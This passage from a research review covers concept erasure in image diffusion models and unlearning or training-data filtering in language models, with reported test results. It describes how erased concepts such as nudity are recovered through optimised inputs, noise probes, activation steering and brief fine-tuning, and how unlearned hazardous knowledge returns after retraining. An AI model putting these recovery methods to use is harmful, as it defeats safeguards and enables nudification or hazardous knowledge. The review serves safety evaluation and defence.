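Ordinary guidance adds a multiple of the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt, which pushes the picture toward the concept. ESD's target subtracts a multiple of that difference, and k sets the size of the multiple. Suppose the dog breeders' club wants its generator to stop drawing cats, and at one spot the original model predicts 0.20 with no prompt and 0.30 for "cat". With k = 1, the target for "cat" is 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10. Ordinary guidance at w = 7.5 gave 0.95 with the original model, but with the retrained model it gives 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.10 − 0.20) = −0.55. The word "cat" now pushes the picture away from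 cats as strongly as it used to push toward them.

The target applies only to the concept's name. It doesn't constrain what the model generates from other words or an empty prompt, so the concept can reappear in either case.

ESD has two versions. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image, and ESD-u changes the rest of the network.

### Editing the link between text and picture

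Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which Gandikota and other colleagues published in 2024, needs no step-by-step training. A cross-attention layer multiplies each word's list of numbers, c, by tables of weights, and the results are all that the rest of the network receives from the prompt. UCE replaces each old table with a new one, W, chosen to make this total as small as possible:

sum over erased words of |W c − W(old) c*|² + sum over kept words of |W c − W(old) c|²

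Here c* is the list for a replacement word. The first sum makes the erased word produce what the replacement used to produce, and the second keeps what other words produce as it was. This problem has an exact solution, so a computer can calculate the new table directly.

In a toy example, suppose the list for "cat" is (1, 0), the list for "dog" is (0, 1), and the old table is (5, 2). "Cat" produces 5 and "dog" produces 2. To replace cats with dogs, both words must produce 2, so the new table is (2, 2). The part of the network that draws cats is unchanged, but the word "cat" no longer sends it the signal 5.

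The edit also affects words that nobody listed. If "tiger" is (0.8, 0.6), it used to produce 5.2 and now produces 2.8, so the model's images of tigers may get worse too. The list (1, 1.5), which belongs to no English word, produces 5 under the new table, so someone who can feed the model numbers instead of words could use it to get a cat.

Minh Pham and colleagues showed in 2023 that real models have this weakness. Without changing a model's weights, they searched for lists of numbers that made supposedly erased concepts reappear. Their technique has since become a routine test, and some newer erasure methods pass it. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to models from which nudity had been erased. The technique made nudity reappear in 46.5% of cases when the concept had been erased with ESD, and in 0.7% when it had been erased with a later method, STEREO.

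### Avoidance and destruction

An image model that no longer draws a church when asked may have lost the ability, or it may only have stopped responding to the word. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) calls the first possibility destruction and the second avoidance. In destruction, the prompt still guides the image toward a church, but the model now assigns church images a low probability, so it produces something similar instead. In avoidance, the model could still draw a church, but the prompt no longer guides it toward one.

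The researchers compared seven methods on ten objects, including a church, a golf ball and a French horn, and three painters' styles. Besides ESD-x, ESD-u and UCE, they tested these four:

- Gradient ascent runs normal training backwards. The developer shows the model pictures of the concept and changes the weights to make its noise predictions worse.
- The task-vector method first trains a copy to be better at the concept, then moves the original weights the opposite way. In these tests, new weights = old weights − 1.75 × (trained weights − old weights).
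- RECE repeats a direct edit like UCE's, each time looking for inputs that still bring the concept back and removing those too.
- STEREO searches for such inputs first and then trains the model against them.

Lu and colleagues looked for the erased concept in several ways. They optimised an input of the kind Pham used, with 100 pictures of the concept and 3,000 training steps, and ran an automated search for prompts. In another test, they added extra noise after every pass, so that the picture could depart from its usual path, and kept the best of 24 attempts. Finally, they had the original model make the first 10 of 50 passes and the erased model finish the picture. The table gives the share of pictures in which an image classifier recognised the object.

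| Method | Plain request | Optimised input | Prompt search | Extra noise | Begun by original model | Unrelated objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 21.9% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 30.7% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 13.0% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 27.7% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 1.1% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
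| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 11.0% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 2.7% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

All seven methods look successful on plain requests, but their results differ on the optimised input. This input raises the classifier's recognition rate for UCE from 4.4% to 71.2%, close to the 78.0% for the unedited model's pictures. The rate for gradient ascent stays at 0.6%.

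An optimised input is a biased test, because the search for it uses pictures of the concept and the input carries some information about them. But the same search with the same pictures recovered almost nothing from the gradient-ascent model, so the input can't contain the whole ability, and UCE's model must have supplied much of it. A comparison with a model that was never trained on pictures of churches would show how much. The gradient-ascent model is a poor substitute, because gradient ascent also damaged it in other ways.

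The results also depend on the test used. RECE did well against the prompt search but badly against the optimised input. STEREO resisted both, but recognition of the erased concept rose to 21.2% when the original model started the picture, because the erased model then only had to continue a broad layout that already existed.

Nudification starts from a photograph, so tests that supply part of a picture are the most relevant to it. Lu and colleagues also blanked out a central square covering about a fifth of a finished picture and had each erased model fill it in. The task-vector model, which had resisted the optimised input, restored recognisable parts of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. For pictures of objects, the classifier recognised between 61.7% and 69.1% of the repaired images, depending on the method. These percentages are weak evidence, because four fifths of each picture was original.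 A separate similarity score for the filled square alone was 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 for UCE and 22.7 for STEREO.

Gradually strengthening an erasure gave further evidence for two mechanisms. With gradient ascent and the task-vector method, the model settled on one substitute for the erased concept, as expected if the prompt still steered the model toward the old concept. With ESD, the substitutes varied, as if the model had received no prompt. Lu and colleagues describe the division between the mechanisms as a tendency. STEREO and the task-vector method resembled destruction in some tests and avoidance in others.

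### What thorough erasure does to other pictures

The last column of the table shows how well the model could still draw the other objects after each erasure. The classifier recognised 78.0% of these pictures from the unedited model, 75.0% after UCE and 52.2% after gradient ascent. Relative to the unedited model, that is a drop of about 4% for UCE and 33% for gradient ascent. Across the seven methods, those that better resisted the optimised input tended to do more damage to the model's ability to draw other objects, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

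Neither method makes a narrow block. UCE leaves most permitted pictures intact but has a high miss rate against anyone who can optimise an input, while gradient ascent has a low miss rate but spoils many permitted pictures. Spoiled pictures are harder to notice than a filter's wrong blocks, because the user sees a refusal when a filter blocks a request, but an erased model returns a bad picture of a French horn without any warning.

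These were also the easy cases for removing one concept without harming others, because a French horn has little in common with a church. Nudity is closely related to swimwear, life drawing and bare arms, and Lu and colleagues report that destruction tends to harm related concepts more than avoidance does. They add that nobody has settled what should happen to related concepts, such as whether erasing Van Gogh should also erase the similar style of Edvard Munch. A company worried about nudification might welcome a model that is also worse at generating bikinis, but a clothes shop using the same model would not.

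The trade-off may not always hold, because the evidence comes from seven methods that one team ran with its own settings. Gradient ascent is among the crudest of these methods, and the team had to cut it from 60 training steps to 10 for two of the objects because longer runs can ruin a model's general usefulness.

### Supplying the missing signal

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (November 2026), Shi, Wei and colleagues audited the internals of models with erased concepts. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. A pattern often corresponds to something recognisable, so researchers can compare the model before and after erasure pattern by pattern.

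The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that described the same scene with and without the concept, for example with a cat in one and a dog in the other. For each pattern they measured how much more strongly it responded to the cat, and calculated how much of that difference survived:

R = (difference in the erased model) / (difference in the original model)

If a pattern responded 2.0 units more to cats before the erasure and 0.2 units more afterwards, R is 0.1, so the erasure has almost eliminated its extra response to cats. The researchers picked 30 patterns with a low R that had responded strongly and consistently to the concept before the erasure. While the erased model was generating a picture, they added the original model's values for those patterns to its internal numbers. They did not change the weights or the prompts. As a control, they added values of the same size to random patterns.

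The nudity test used prompts from which the erased models no longer produced nudity. The original model produced nudity from 91% of these prompts.

| Erasure method | Nudity with the chosen patterns | Nudity with random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| MACE | 77% | 0% |
| SPEED | 74% | 0% |
| ESD-x | 71% | 6% |
| UCE | 59% | 5% |
| ESD-u | 48% | 0% |

MACE and SPEED are newer methods that, like UCE and ESD-x, change only the cross-attention layers. The audit covered 13 concepts and six erasure methods, and the researchers could test 67 of the combinations. They counted a concept as recovered if the chosen patterns beat random ones by at least 20 percentage points and passed a statistical test. That happened in 26 of 28 combinations involving objects or nudity, but in only 14 of 39 involving artists' styles or copyrighted characters and logos. Monet's style never came back, and Pikachu appeared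 in at most 25% of pictures.

A signal spread over all the internal numbers brought back the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner more often than one limited to 30 patterns, so the weak results for styles don't show that erasure works better on them.

Shi and colleagues give a more basic caveat about the successes. The added signal comes from the original model and could produce the concept even when the prompt didn't mention it, so some of the concept may have arrived with the signal. A recovery therefore shows that the erased model still responds to the signal, but not how much of the concept it has kept. The signal could supply only so much, because it was the same at every point of the picture and at every pass. Something in the erased model had to turn it into a body with its parts in the right places. A good deal of the ability probably remained, though the researchers leave the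 question open.

The success rates are probably too high. Shi and colleagues call the main results exploratory because they had adjusted the method after seeing some test results and reported the better of two settings for each combination. For cats erased with UCE, the success rate in the main test was 76%. When they fixed everything in advance and used new scenes, the detector found cats in 7 of 48 pictures (15%), against none of 48 with random patterns. The detector could also mistake a patch of cat fur for a cat. Three human raters found both a recognisable cat and the requested scene in 10 of 20 pictures, against 1 of 20 for the control.

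The method requires the original model, so it would be pointless as an attack, because anyone who has the original can use that model directly. It is more useful to a developer who wants to check an erasure before releasing a model whose original has never been public.

### Four photographs of a dog

People who download an image model often train it on a few pictures to teach it a pet, a product or a face. In *Erased but Recoverable* (November 2026), Li, Xiong and colleagues tested whether this undoes an erasure. They trained models with nudity erased for 200 steps each on four photographs of a dog, using three common methods (DreamBooth, LoRA and Custom Diffusion). They then gave the models prompts that tend to produce nudity. The paper gives some of the clearest evidence on the subject because the new training data had nothing to do with the erased concept.

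| Erasure method | Before | After DreamBooth | After LoRA | After Custom Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-Me-Not | 52% | 83% | 70% | 81% |
| ESD | 44% | 50% | 57% | 34% |
| UCE | 28% | 54% | 53% | 58% |
| Co-Erasing | 2% | 30% | 25% | 17% |
| ResAlign | 12% | 14% | 14% | 12% |
| SHACE | 2% | 6% | 4% | 2% |

Fine-tuning a model with DreamBooth on four pictures of a dog can't teach it what a naked person looks like. Models that produced nudity more often afterwards must have kept the ability, and by the cost test the erasure had only obscured it. The most striking case is Co-Erasing, which looked nearly perfect before the fine-tuning. Its failure rate against optimised prompts rose from 12% to 77% afterwards.

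The effect was smaller for other concepts. After DreamBooth, ESD's failures rose from 2% to 24% for guns and from 2% to 8% for Van Gogh's style, while UCE's stayed at 2% for Van Gogh's style. One figure in the table fell, for ESD after Custom Diffusion.

The absolute percentages for nudity should be read with caution, because the researchers counted a failure whenever NudeNet found any of nine kinds of exposure, including feet, armpits and bellies. Many of the "failures" may be people in sandals or short tops. Comparing the percentages from before and after training is more reliable, because the same detector and rule applied to both.

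The last method in the table, SHACE, is the researchers' own defence. An attention layer contains several "heads", which work in parallel and each contribute part of the result. The researchers fine-tuned the original model on harmless subjects and noted which heads changed least. Fine-tuning an erased model tended to leave these heads close to their original behaviour, so an erasure that relied on altering them might not last. SHACE therefore leaves the 30 most stable heads unchanged and erases the concept elsewhere.

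SHACE's protected heads help a good deal against ordinary fine-tuning. With guns erased, the failure rate after DreamBooth was 6% with SHACE and 34% for the same method without protected heads. SHACE's failure rate was still only 8% after 600 steps instead of 200, and it was 4% after training on pictures of a person or a vase.

The result is more convincing than the explanation for it, because protecting some heads seems to matter more than protecting stable ones. When the researchers protected 30 random heads, or the 30 least stable ones, the failure rate on ordinary prompts after DreamBooth was 4% either way, slightly lower than with the stable heads. The stable heads had a clear advantage only against optimised prompts, where the failure rate was 16%, compared with 42% for the random heads and 38% for the least stable ones. Most of that gap existed before the fine-tuning.

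SHACE also offers no general guarantee against someone training the model on pictures of the erased concept itself, as its developers acknowledge. A person who wants to restore nudity would train the model on nude pictures rather than pictures of a dog.

### Methods built to resist attack

Newer methods train against the well-known weaknesses of ESD and UCE. STEREO first searches for inputs that revive the erased concept, then removes what those inputs revealed. In Lu and colleagues' tests, this made it far harder to get around than the early methods, but the classifier recognised only 52.8% of unrelated objects afterwards.

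*AEGIS* notes that a single word represents a concept poorly. Erasing "nudity" with ESD changed the model's response to "naked" a lot, but its responses to "sexual" and "erotic" only a little. AEGIS therefore searches for a list of numbers near the middle of the cluster of related words and uses it in ESD's target instead of the single word. This change alone reduced the success rate of one automated prompt attack from 76% to 26%.

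The method also tries to preserve the model's ability to make other pictures, without needing examples of them. It keeps the weights close to their original values by correcting any training step that would move them further away. Suppose the weights have already moved along one axis, and the next step would move them another 0.5 along it and 0.5 along a second axis. The full correction removes the step's movement along the first axis and keeps its movement along the second, so the erasure can continue in a direction that changes the original model less.

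The table shows how often three automated prompt attacks produced nudity. It also gives FID, a standard measure of image quality that compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones, and a lower FID is better.

| Model | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 100% | 100% | 83.1% | 16.7 |
| UCE | 93.6% | 79.6% | 33.1% | 17.1 |
| ESD | 87.9% | 73.2% | 69.7% | 18.2 |
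| STEREO | 45.8% | 14.1% | 7.0% | 18.3 |
| SalUn | 19.9% | 11.3% | 7.0% | 33.6 |
| AEGIS | 12.1% | 8.5% | 3.5% | 17.4 |

SalUn, which changes only the weights that matter most for the concept, resisted the attacks well but doubled the FID. AEGIS resisted them better and had a lower FID, so at least for nudity and these attacks, a model can be made resistant without losing much image quality. However, FID can miss damage, because it averages over many kinds of picture and a model can produce good-looking pictures of the wrong thing. STEREO's FID is only slightly worse than the unedited model's, but Lu and colleagues found that it spoiled about a third of the unrelated objects they asked for.

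All three attacks in the table work through the prompt. *VisualErase*, from October 2026, also used a text-free probe, which looks for starting noise that makes the model produce the concept with an empty prompt. After STEREO was used to erase nudity, the prompt attacks succeeded about 1% of the time or less, but the text-free probe succeeded in 47.5% of cases, compared with 42.4% for the original model. By this measure, STEREO had removed nothing.

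Xiang and colleagues designed their own method to close this gap. They took 109 pictures containing nudity and used an image editor to add clothes to each, leaving the person, pose and scene unchanged. During training, they add noise to the unclothed picture and give the model this target:

target = added noise + (a / s) × (unclothed picture − clothed picture)

Here a and s are the shares of picture and noise in the mixture. In ordinary training, a model learns to predict only the added noise. This model learns to predict the nudity as noise too, so removing the predicted noise leaves a clothed person. It trains both with and without prompts, and the training without prompts accounts for most of the effect. In a test with Van Gogh's style, the text-free probe succeeded in 66% of cases when the researchers trained only with prompts and 2% when they trained only without them.

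The finished method reduced the probe's success on nudity from 42.4% to zero. Six kinds of prompt attack together succeeded on only one picture. FID rose from 14.0 to 15.5. Some of the resulting pictures show a clothed person, and others show a blur where the body would be.

This is the best result so far against attacks that don't change the weights, but it has two weaknesses as evidence. Xiang and several of the same colleagues also developed the text-free probe, so they knew in advance which test their method had to pass, and other teams may find probes that it fails. Also, none of the seven attacks retrains the model, though someone with the weights would most likely do that. Language models have the same problem after unlearning. A developer can also try to keep the material out of the training data.

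Success rates from these papers can't be compared. On unoptimised prompts, ESD's model produced nudity 44% of the time in *Erased but Recoverable*, 20.4% in *AEGIS* and 2.5% in *VisualErase*. The papers used different prompts and different ways of detecting nudity. Xiang and colleagues replaced NudeNet with a vision-language model because NudeNet often flagged censored or harmless pictures. For STEREO under the P4D attack, the figures are 45.8% in *AEGIS* and zero in *VisualErase*.

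### How far the results reach

Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 are small by current standards. Their denoising network has fewer than a billion weights, while FLUX.2 [dev] has 32 billion. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists erasure methods for newer designs, including Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX and video models, but there is much less evidence on whether concepts stay erased in them. Shi and colleagues tried their audit on one FLUX model after erasing a breed of dog from it. The dog reappeared in 11 of 48 pictures with the chosen patterns and in 8 of 48 with random ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. This test of one concept and one method can't show whether erasure is more thorough in FLUX or the audit works less well on it.

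ESD trains a model to match target noise predictions, so it has no obvious use in a generator that produces a picture token by token, as GPT-4o's did. Users of a hosted service can't feed in lists of numbers, alter the model's internal activity or finish a picture that another model began, so the figures relevant to them are those for ordinary and optimised prompts. Filters would also catch some of the images of the erased concept that the model still produced. The provider could run the other tests itself, and the results would matter if the weights leaked.

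Nearly all of these tests had the model draw a nude from a text prompt. None tested nudification by giving an erased model a photograph of a clothed person and an instruction to undress them. Cinder's tests of FLUX.2 included such edits but no retraining, and no published test includes both.

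## Relearning after unlearning, and leaving material out of training

Several image models that had undergone concept erasure could generate nudity again after being trained on just four photographs of a dog. Researchers can test relearning more precisely in language models by removing a list of facts, retraining the model on some of them and asking it about the others. They have also tried leaving a subject out of a language model's training data from the start, instead of removing it afterward.

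### How RMU works

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) is one of the most widely tested methods. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced it together with several thousand multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover material that is close to hazardous knowledge but safe to publish.

Each layer of a language model turns the text into lists of numbers and passes them to the next layer. RMU changes these numbers at one layer. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the model and trains a second copy on texts about the subject to forget, mixed with ordinary encyclopedia articles. Training reduces

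loss = |N(forget) − c × u|² + α × |N(keep) − F(keep)|²

N and F are the numbers that the new copy and the frozen copy produce at the chosen layer. u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far to push in that direction, and α sets the weight of the second term. The first term pushes the numbers for every text about the forgotten subject toward the same meaningless point, and the second keeps the numbers for other texts as they were.

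Suppose the original model turns a sentence about viruses into (2, 1) and one about football into (1, 3). If u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, the new copy should turn the virus sentence into (6, 8) and still turn the football sentence into (1, 3). Any other sentence about viruses should also become (6, 8), so the later layers get the same input whatever the sentence says. RMU changes the weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it.

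| Model | Biosecurity questions | Cybersecurity questions | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, 7 billion weights | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi, 34 billion weights | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Guessing would score 25%, so RMU removed most of the models' measurable advantage over guessing, and it lowered their general knowledge scores by only one or two points. Three older methods did worse on Zephyr, leaving its biosecurity score between 43.8% and 59.5% and lowering its general knowledge score by 7 to 17 points.

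The general average hides some damage, because RMU also removed introductory virology and computer security. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, looked for such damage inside four language models after each of 12 unlearning methods. They calculated how strongly the model's prediction errors on a text depend on each weight they examined, and how much this pattern changed after unlearning. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, RMU changed the pattern by 7.05% for hazardous texts, 6.04% for harmless texts from the same fields and 0.24% for general texts. The model's probability for the correct next token fell by a factor of roughly 10,000 on the hazardous texts and roughly 100 on the related harmless ones. RMU therefore damages the model's handling of related subjects as well as the hazardous material.

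TRIAGE shows that methods with similar test scores can change the inside of a model in very different ways. In the same Llama model, three of the 12 methods barely changed the pattern for any kind of text. TRIAGE doesn't test whether knowledge comes back, and a large change inside a model doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, suggest that RMU's random direction adds noise that obscures the model's access to what it knows. They tried a variant that adds a chosen direction to the original numbers instead of replacing them. A random direction lowered Zephyr's score on the hazardous questions from 54.4% to 25.6%. A direction associated with truthful answers lowered it almost as far, to 28.2%, and also raised the model's score on a truthfulness test from 55.0% to 62.3%. With a direction associated with positive sentiment, the model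 unlearned the hazardous material but also misread 44.9% of negative film reviews as positive, up from 13.3%. If several unrelated directions all cause forgetting, it probably happens because the added direction obscures the knowledge, but these scores don't measure how much of the knowledge remains.

### Retraining on some facts to recover the others

Retraining a model on the removed facts doesn't show whether it had kept them, because the training may teach them again. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) found a way to avoid this problem.

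They began with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, a model trained on the world's texts would have slightly different weights. Unlearning has removed the fact only if nobody could work out from the remaining weights which year was right. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where U(θ) stands for the weights after unlearning, Y is the correct answer, and I measures how much one reveals about the other.

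To estimate how much unlearned information remains in a model's weights, Deeb and Roger collected facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events in the twentieth century. They made a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights unlearn all of these facts, retrained it on 628 of them, and asked it about the other 157. If the model can answer those questions again, the information must still have been in its weights, because the retraining facts don't reveal the answers.

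recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining) / (original model's accuracy on them after the same retraining)

The researchers tested RMU and two other methods on event years, general-knowledge subjects and a version of the hazardous questions. One of the other methods, gradient difference, reverses training on the unwanted facts and trains normally on everything else. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. When unlearning was mild enough to lower the model's accuracy on other material by at most 5%, the recovery rate was at least 88% in every case. Because the questions have four options, guessing alone would give a rate well above zero, but far below 88%.

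Stronger unlearning didn't remove the event years from the model. The researchers strengthened RMU until the model's accuracy on material it was supposed to keep fell to 25%, and retraining still recovered the event years.

Facts that a model learned recently can be harder to recover after unlearning than facts from its original training. Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years, taught these to the model by fine-tuning, and then applied three unlearning methods to remove them. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. A model that had never learned the birth years reached only 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, which confirms that it couldn't infer some of them from others. Many tests of unlearning also use facts taught shortly beforehand, so they may make a method look more thorough than it would be on knowledge from a model's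 original training.

If held-out facts return in the relearning test, the model had kept them, but it may also have kept facts that don't return. An unlearning method could hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that retraining on some facts would not restore the others. Deeb and Roger made a model that could suppress particular birthdays while still answering questions about others, and retraining raised its accuracy from 35% to 83%. This result supports the test, but it covers only one way of hiding facts.

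The test also works only if the facts are independent of each other. Deeb and Roger note that it doesn't suit a skill such as programming, where practice on one problem helps with the next. Drawing a body is a skill of this kind, so for an image model, training on unrelated pictures is a cleaner test than training on some nudes and asking for others.

### Newer relearning tests

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, ran this kind of test on two newer models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, each with about 3 billion weights. The models had to forget facts about celebrities, such as which country a person comes from. The researchers then retrained them on 10% or 30% of the forgotten facts, or on 1,000 everyday instructions unrelated to the facts. The table shows the percentage of the other forgotten facts that the models got right, which was 0% in every case before retraining.

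| Unlearning method | Llama: 10% of facts | Llama: 30% of facts | Llama: unrelated text | Qwen: 10% of facts | Qwen: 30% of facts | Qwen: unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4% | 73.3% | 16.7% | 52.6% | 66.7% | 63.6% |
| Gradient difference | 48.1% | 54.8% | 33.3% | 27.8% | 42.9% | 23.3% |
| NPO | 18.3% | 18.8% | 18.6% | 23.3% | 47.9% | 18.2% |
| RMU | 52.6% | 75.5% | 14.3% | 42.1% | 46.7% | 23.8% |
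| SSIUU | 14.8% | 14.3% | 13.3% | 4.8% | 29.4% | 13.0% |

NPO, or negative preference optimisation, trains the model to treat the forgotten answers as rejected ones. SSIUU is the researchers' own method.

Many of the correct answers in the last column for each model could be luck, because Yang and colleagues stopped unlearning when accuracy fell to 33%, apparently the level of guessing. In most cases, retraining on some of the facts clearly raised accuracy on others above that level, while retraining on unrelated text usually left scores that guessing could explain. The clear exception is Qwen after gradient ascent, which reached 63.6% after retraining on unrelated text. Gradient ascent had also cut Qwen's accuracy from 74.8% to 36.2% on facts it was supposed to keep. The unrelated training may have repaired this general damage and brought back the forgotten facts along with the rest. Scores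 such as 68.4%, which is 13 out of 19, suggest that the researchers tested only about 20 facts at a time, so small differences in the table mean little.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the reason. They estimated how much each neuron (a single number inside the network) helps or hinders the forgotten answer:

influence = the neuron's value × the change in the answer's probability per unit of that value

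Erasing a fact should weaken the neurons that support the answer. Instead, unlearning mostly made other neurons suppress it. Suppose the supporting neurons contribute +5 both before and after unlearning, but other neurons now contribute −6. The answer disappears, but any training that weakens the negative contribution brings it back. SSIUU penalises growth in this negative contribution, so unlearning has to weaken the support instead. It had the lowest score in all six columns, though only one team has tested it here, on small models.

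Unlearning one subject can be partly undone by unlearning others. In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to remove biology from a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, which cut its accuracy on biology questions from 64.0% to 36.3%. The biology score rose to 41.1% after they removed chemistry and to 44.7% after they removed physics, so about 30% of the lost accuracy returned without any retraining on biology. A company that runs a new round of unlearning for each complaint could have the same problem.

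Their alternative inserts a projection after some of the layers. A projection removes part of a list of numbers. For example, one that sets the second number to zero turns (3, 4) into (3, 0). Applying it again changes nothing, so later rounds don't undo earlier ones. After five passes of retraining on related biology, accuracy on the removed topic was 38.3%, compared with at least 50.6% for the other methods. But the projection is an added step in the computation, so unless the developer merges it into the neighbouring weights, someone with the model file could presumably leave it out, as with Stable Diffusion's safety filter.

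### Looking for absent knowledge inside a model

Retraining a model many times is slow, so researchers have looked for direct signs that knowledge is missing. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, can miss knowledge that is present or detect knowledge that is absent. *The WMDP Benchmark* reports that probes did only slightly better than chance on models treated with RMU. This looked like evidence of removal until Deeb and Roger recovered the answers by retraining. Jang and colleagues found that the one rewording that revived an unlearned model's answers also let a probe detect them. With the original wording, the probe had missed knowledge that the model still had.

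*Probe-Geometry Alignment* shows the opposite pattern. After training a small model to imitate one that had never memorised a sentence, the researchers could still recognise the sentence from the model's internal activity with 92.2% accuracy. A signal like this doesn't prove stored knowledge either. The paper's main measure of memorisation was 0.19 on a network with random weights, compared with 0.32 for the trained version, so part of the signal came from the network's design. An auditor can also misread a probe's low accuracy. If a probe gets only 5% of yes-or-no questions right, reversing its answers would get 95% right, so the information is still there.

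Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, point out that to be certain a model is ignorant of a subject, you need one whose training data provably left the subject out, which is usually too expensive to make. They instead compared questions about Harry Potter with questions about invented authors, whom no model can have learned about. For each question, they subtracted the model's internal numbers for an anonymous version from those for the original. The differences pointed in similar directions when the model knew the subject and scattered when it didn't, which separated the two subjects in all ten models.

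The measure was less useful after unlearning. Across about 45 combinations of model, subject and method, models with more scattering tended to recover less when the researchers put helpful examples in the prompt (rank correlation about −0.51). For some other attacks, more scattering went with more recovery. A developer could use the measure to choose which models to test first, but not to certify that a model has forgotten a subject.

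### Never teaching the subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on data that left out the biology behind the WMDP questions. They also trained an otherwise similar model on the full data for comparison.

They had a language model build a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms from about 15,000 papers on the unwanted subjects. Their strong filter discarded every document that contained at least two of these terms. This removed 8.42% of the main training data and 9.36% of a smaller, more specialised collection used at the end of training. A weaker version sent the suspect documents in this smaller collection to a classifier, which kept about half of them.

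The blocklist caught about 98% of the hazardous documents in a test sample, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The researchers accepted this because they cared more about missing hazardous documents than about blocking harmless ones. Even the most thorough version of the filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

The models had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens.

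| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weaker filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous biology, each answer judged separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

When the filtered models had to judge each answer without seeing the others, they did about as well as guessing. They did better on multiple choice, probably because the options contain clues. On the original WMDP biology questions, always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues had dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, but some clues may have remained. The filters had little effect on general ability. The strong one lowered the average score by about half a point, and the weaker one raised it.

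Next, the researchers tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them on 24,453 papers about the unwanted subjects for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this substantially, while safeguards added to finished models usually fail within a few hundred steps. When the researchers trained on encyclopedia articles instead, the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change, because these models had no hidden knowledge for unrelated training to uncover. The same harmless training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, scrambles a finished model's internal numbers for unwanted texts.

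The clearest difference between unlearning facts and never teaching them is that a few hundred examples can revive unlearned facts that the examples don't contain, whereas facts filtered out of training have to be supplied. Restoring an ability to a filtered model takes, by definition, the same effort as teaching it to a model that never had it, so the ratio r is 1 and only the absolute effort matters.

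The 10,000 steps took only about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect the training material to be harder to obtain. The WMDP questions and papers cost more than $200,000 to assemble, and collecting information on truly dangerous biology would need rarer expertise. Nude pictures, by contrast, are all over the internet, and anyone could use them to teach an image model what a filter left out.

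The experiment has other limits. The models handled only text and had less knowledge than other open models of their size, and even the unfiltered one didn't score very high on the hazardous questions. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology to the training data to make the models harder to teach. This had no convincing benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions.

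Filtering works better on some kinds of behaviour than others. When other teams removed toxic text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply. Friedrich and colleagues' results suggest that generating full nudity is more like precise knowledge. Putting a stranger in a bikini seems closer to a general tendency, because a model can learn the necessary skills from a clothes shop's catalogue.

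### A new model from an unlearned one

A developer who has already trained a model may not want to retrain from scratch on filtered data. Lee and colleagues propose a shortcut based on distillation, which means training one model (the student) to copy the outputs of another. The developer first unlearns the unwanted ability in the usual shallow way, then trains a student that starts from random weights to copy the unlearned model. A hidden ability doesn't show in the outputs, so the student has little chance to learn it.

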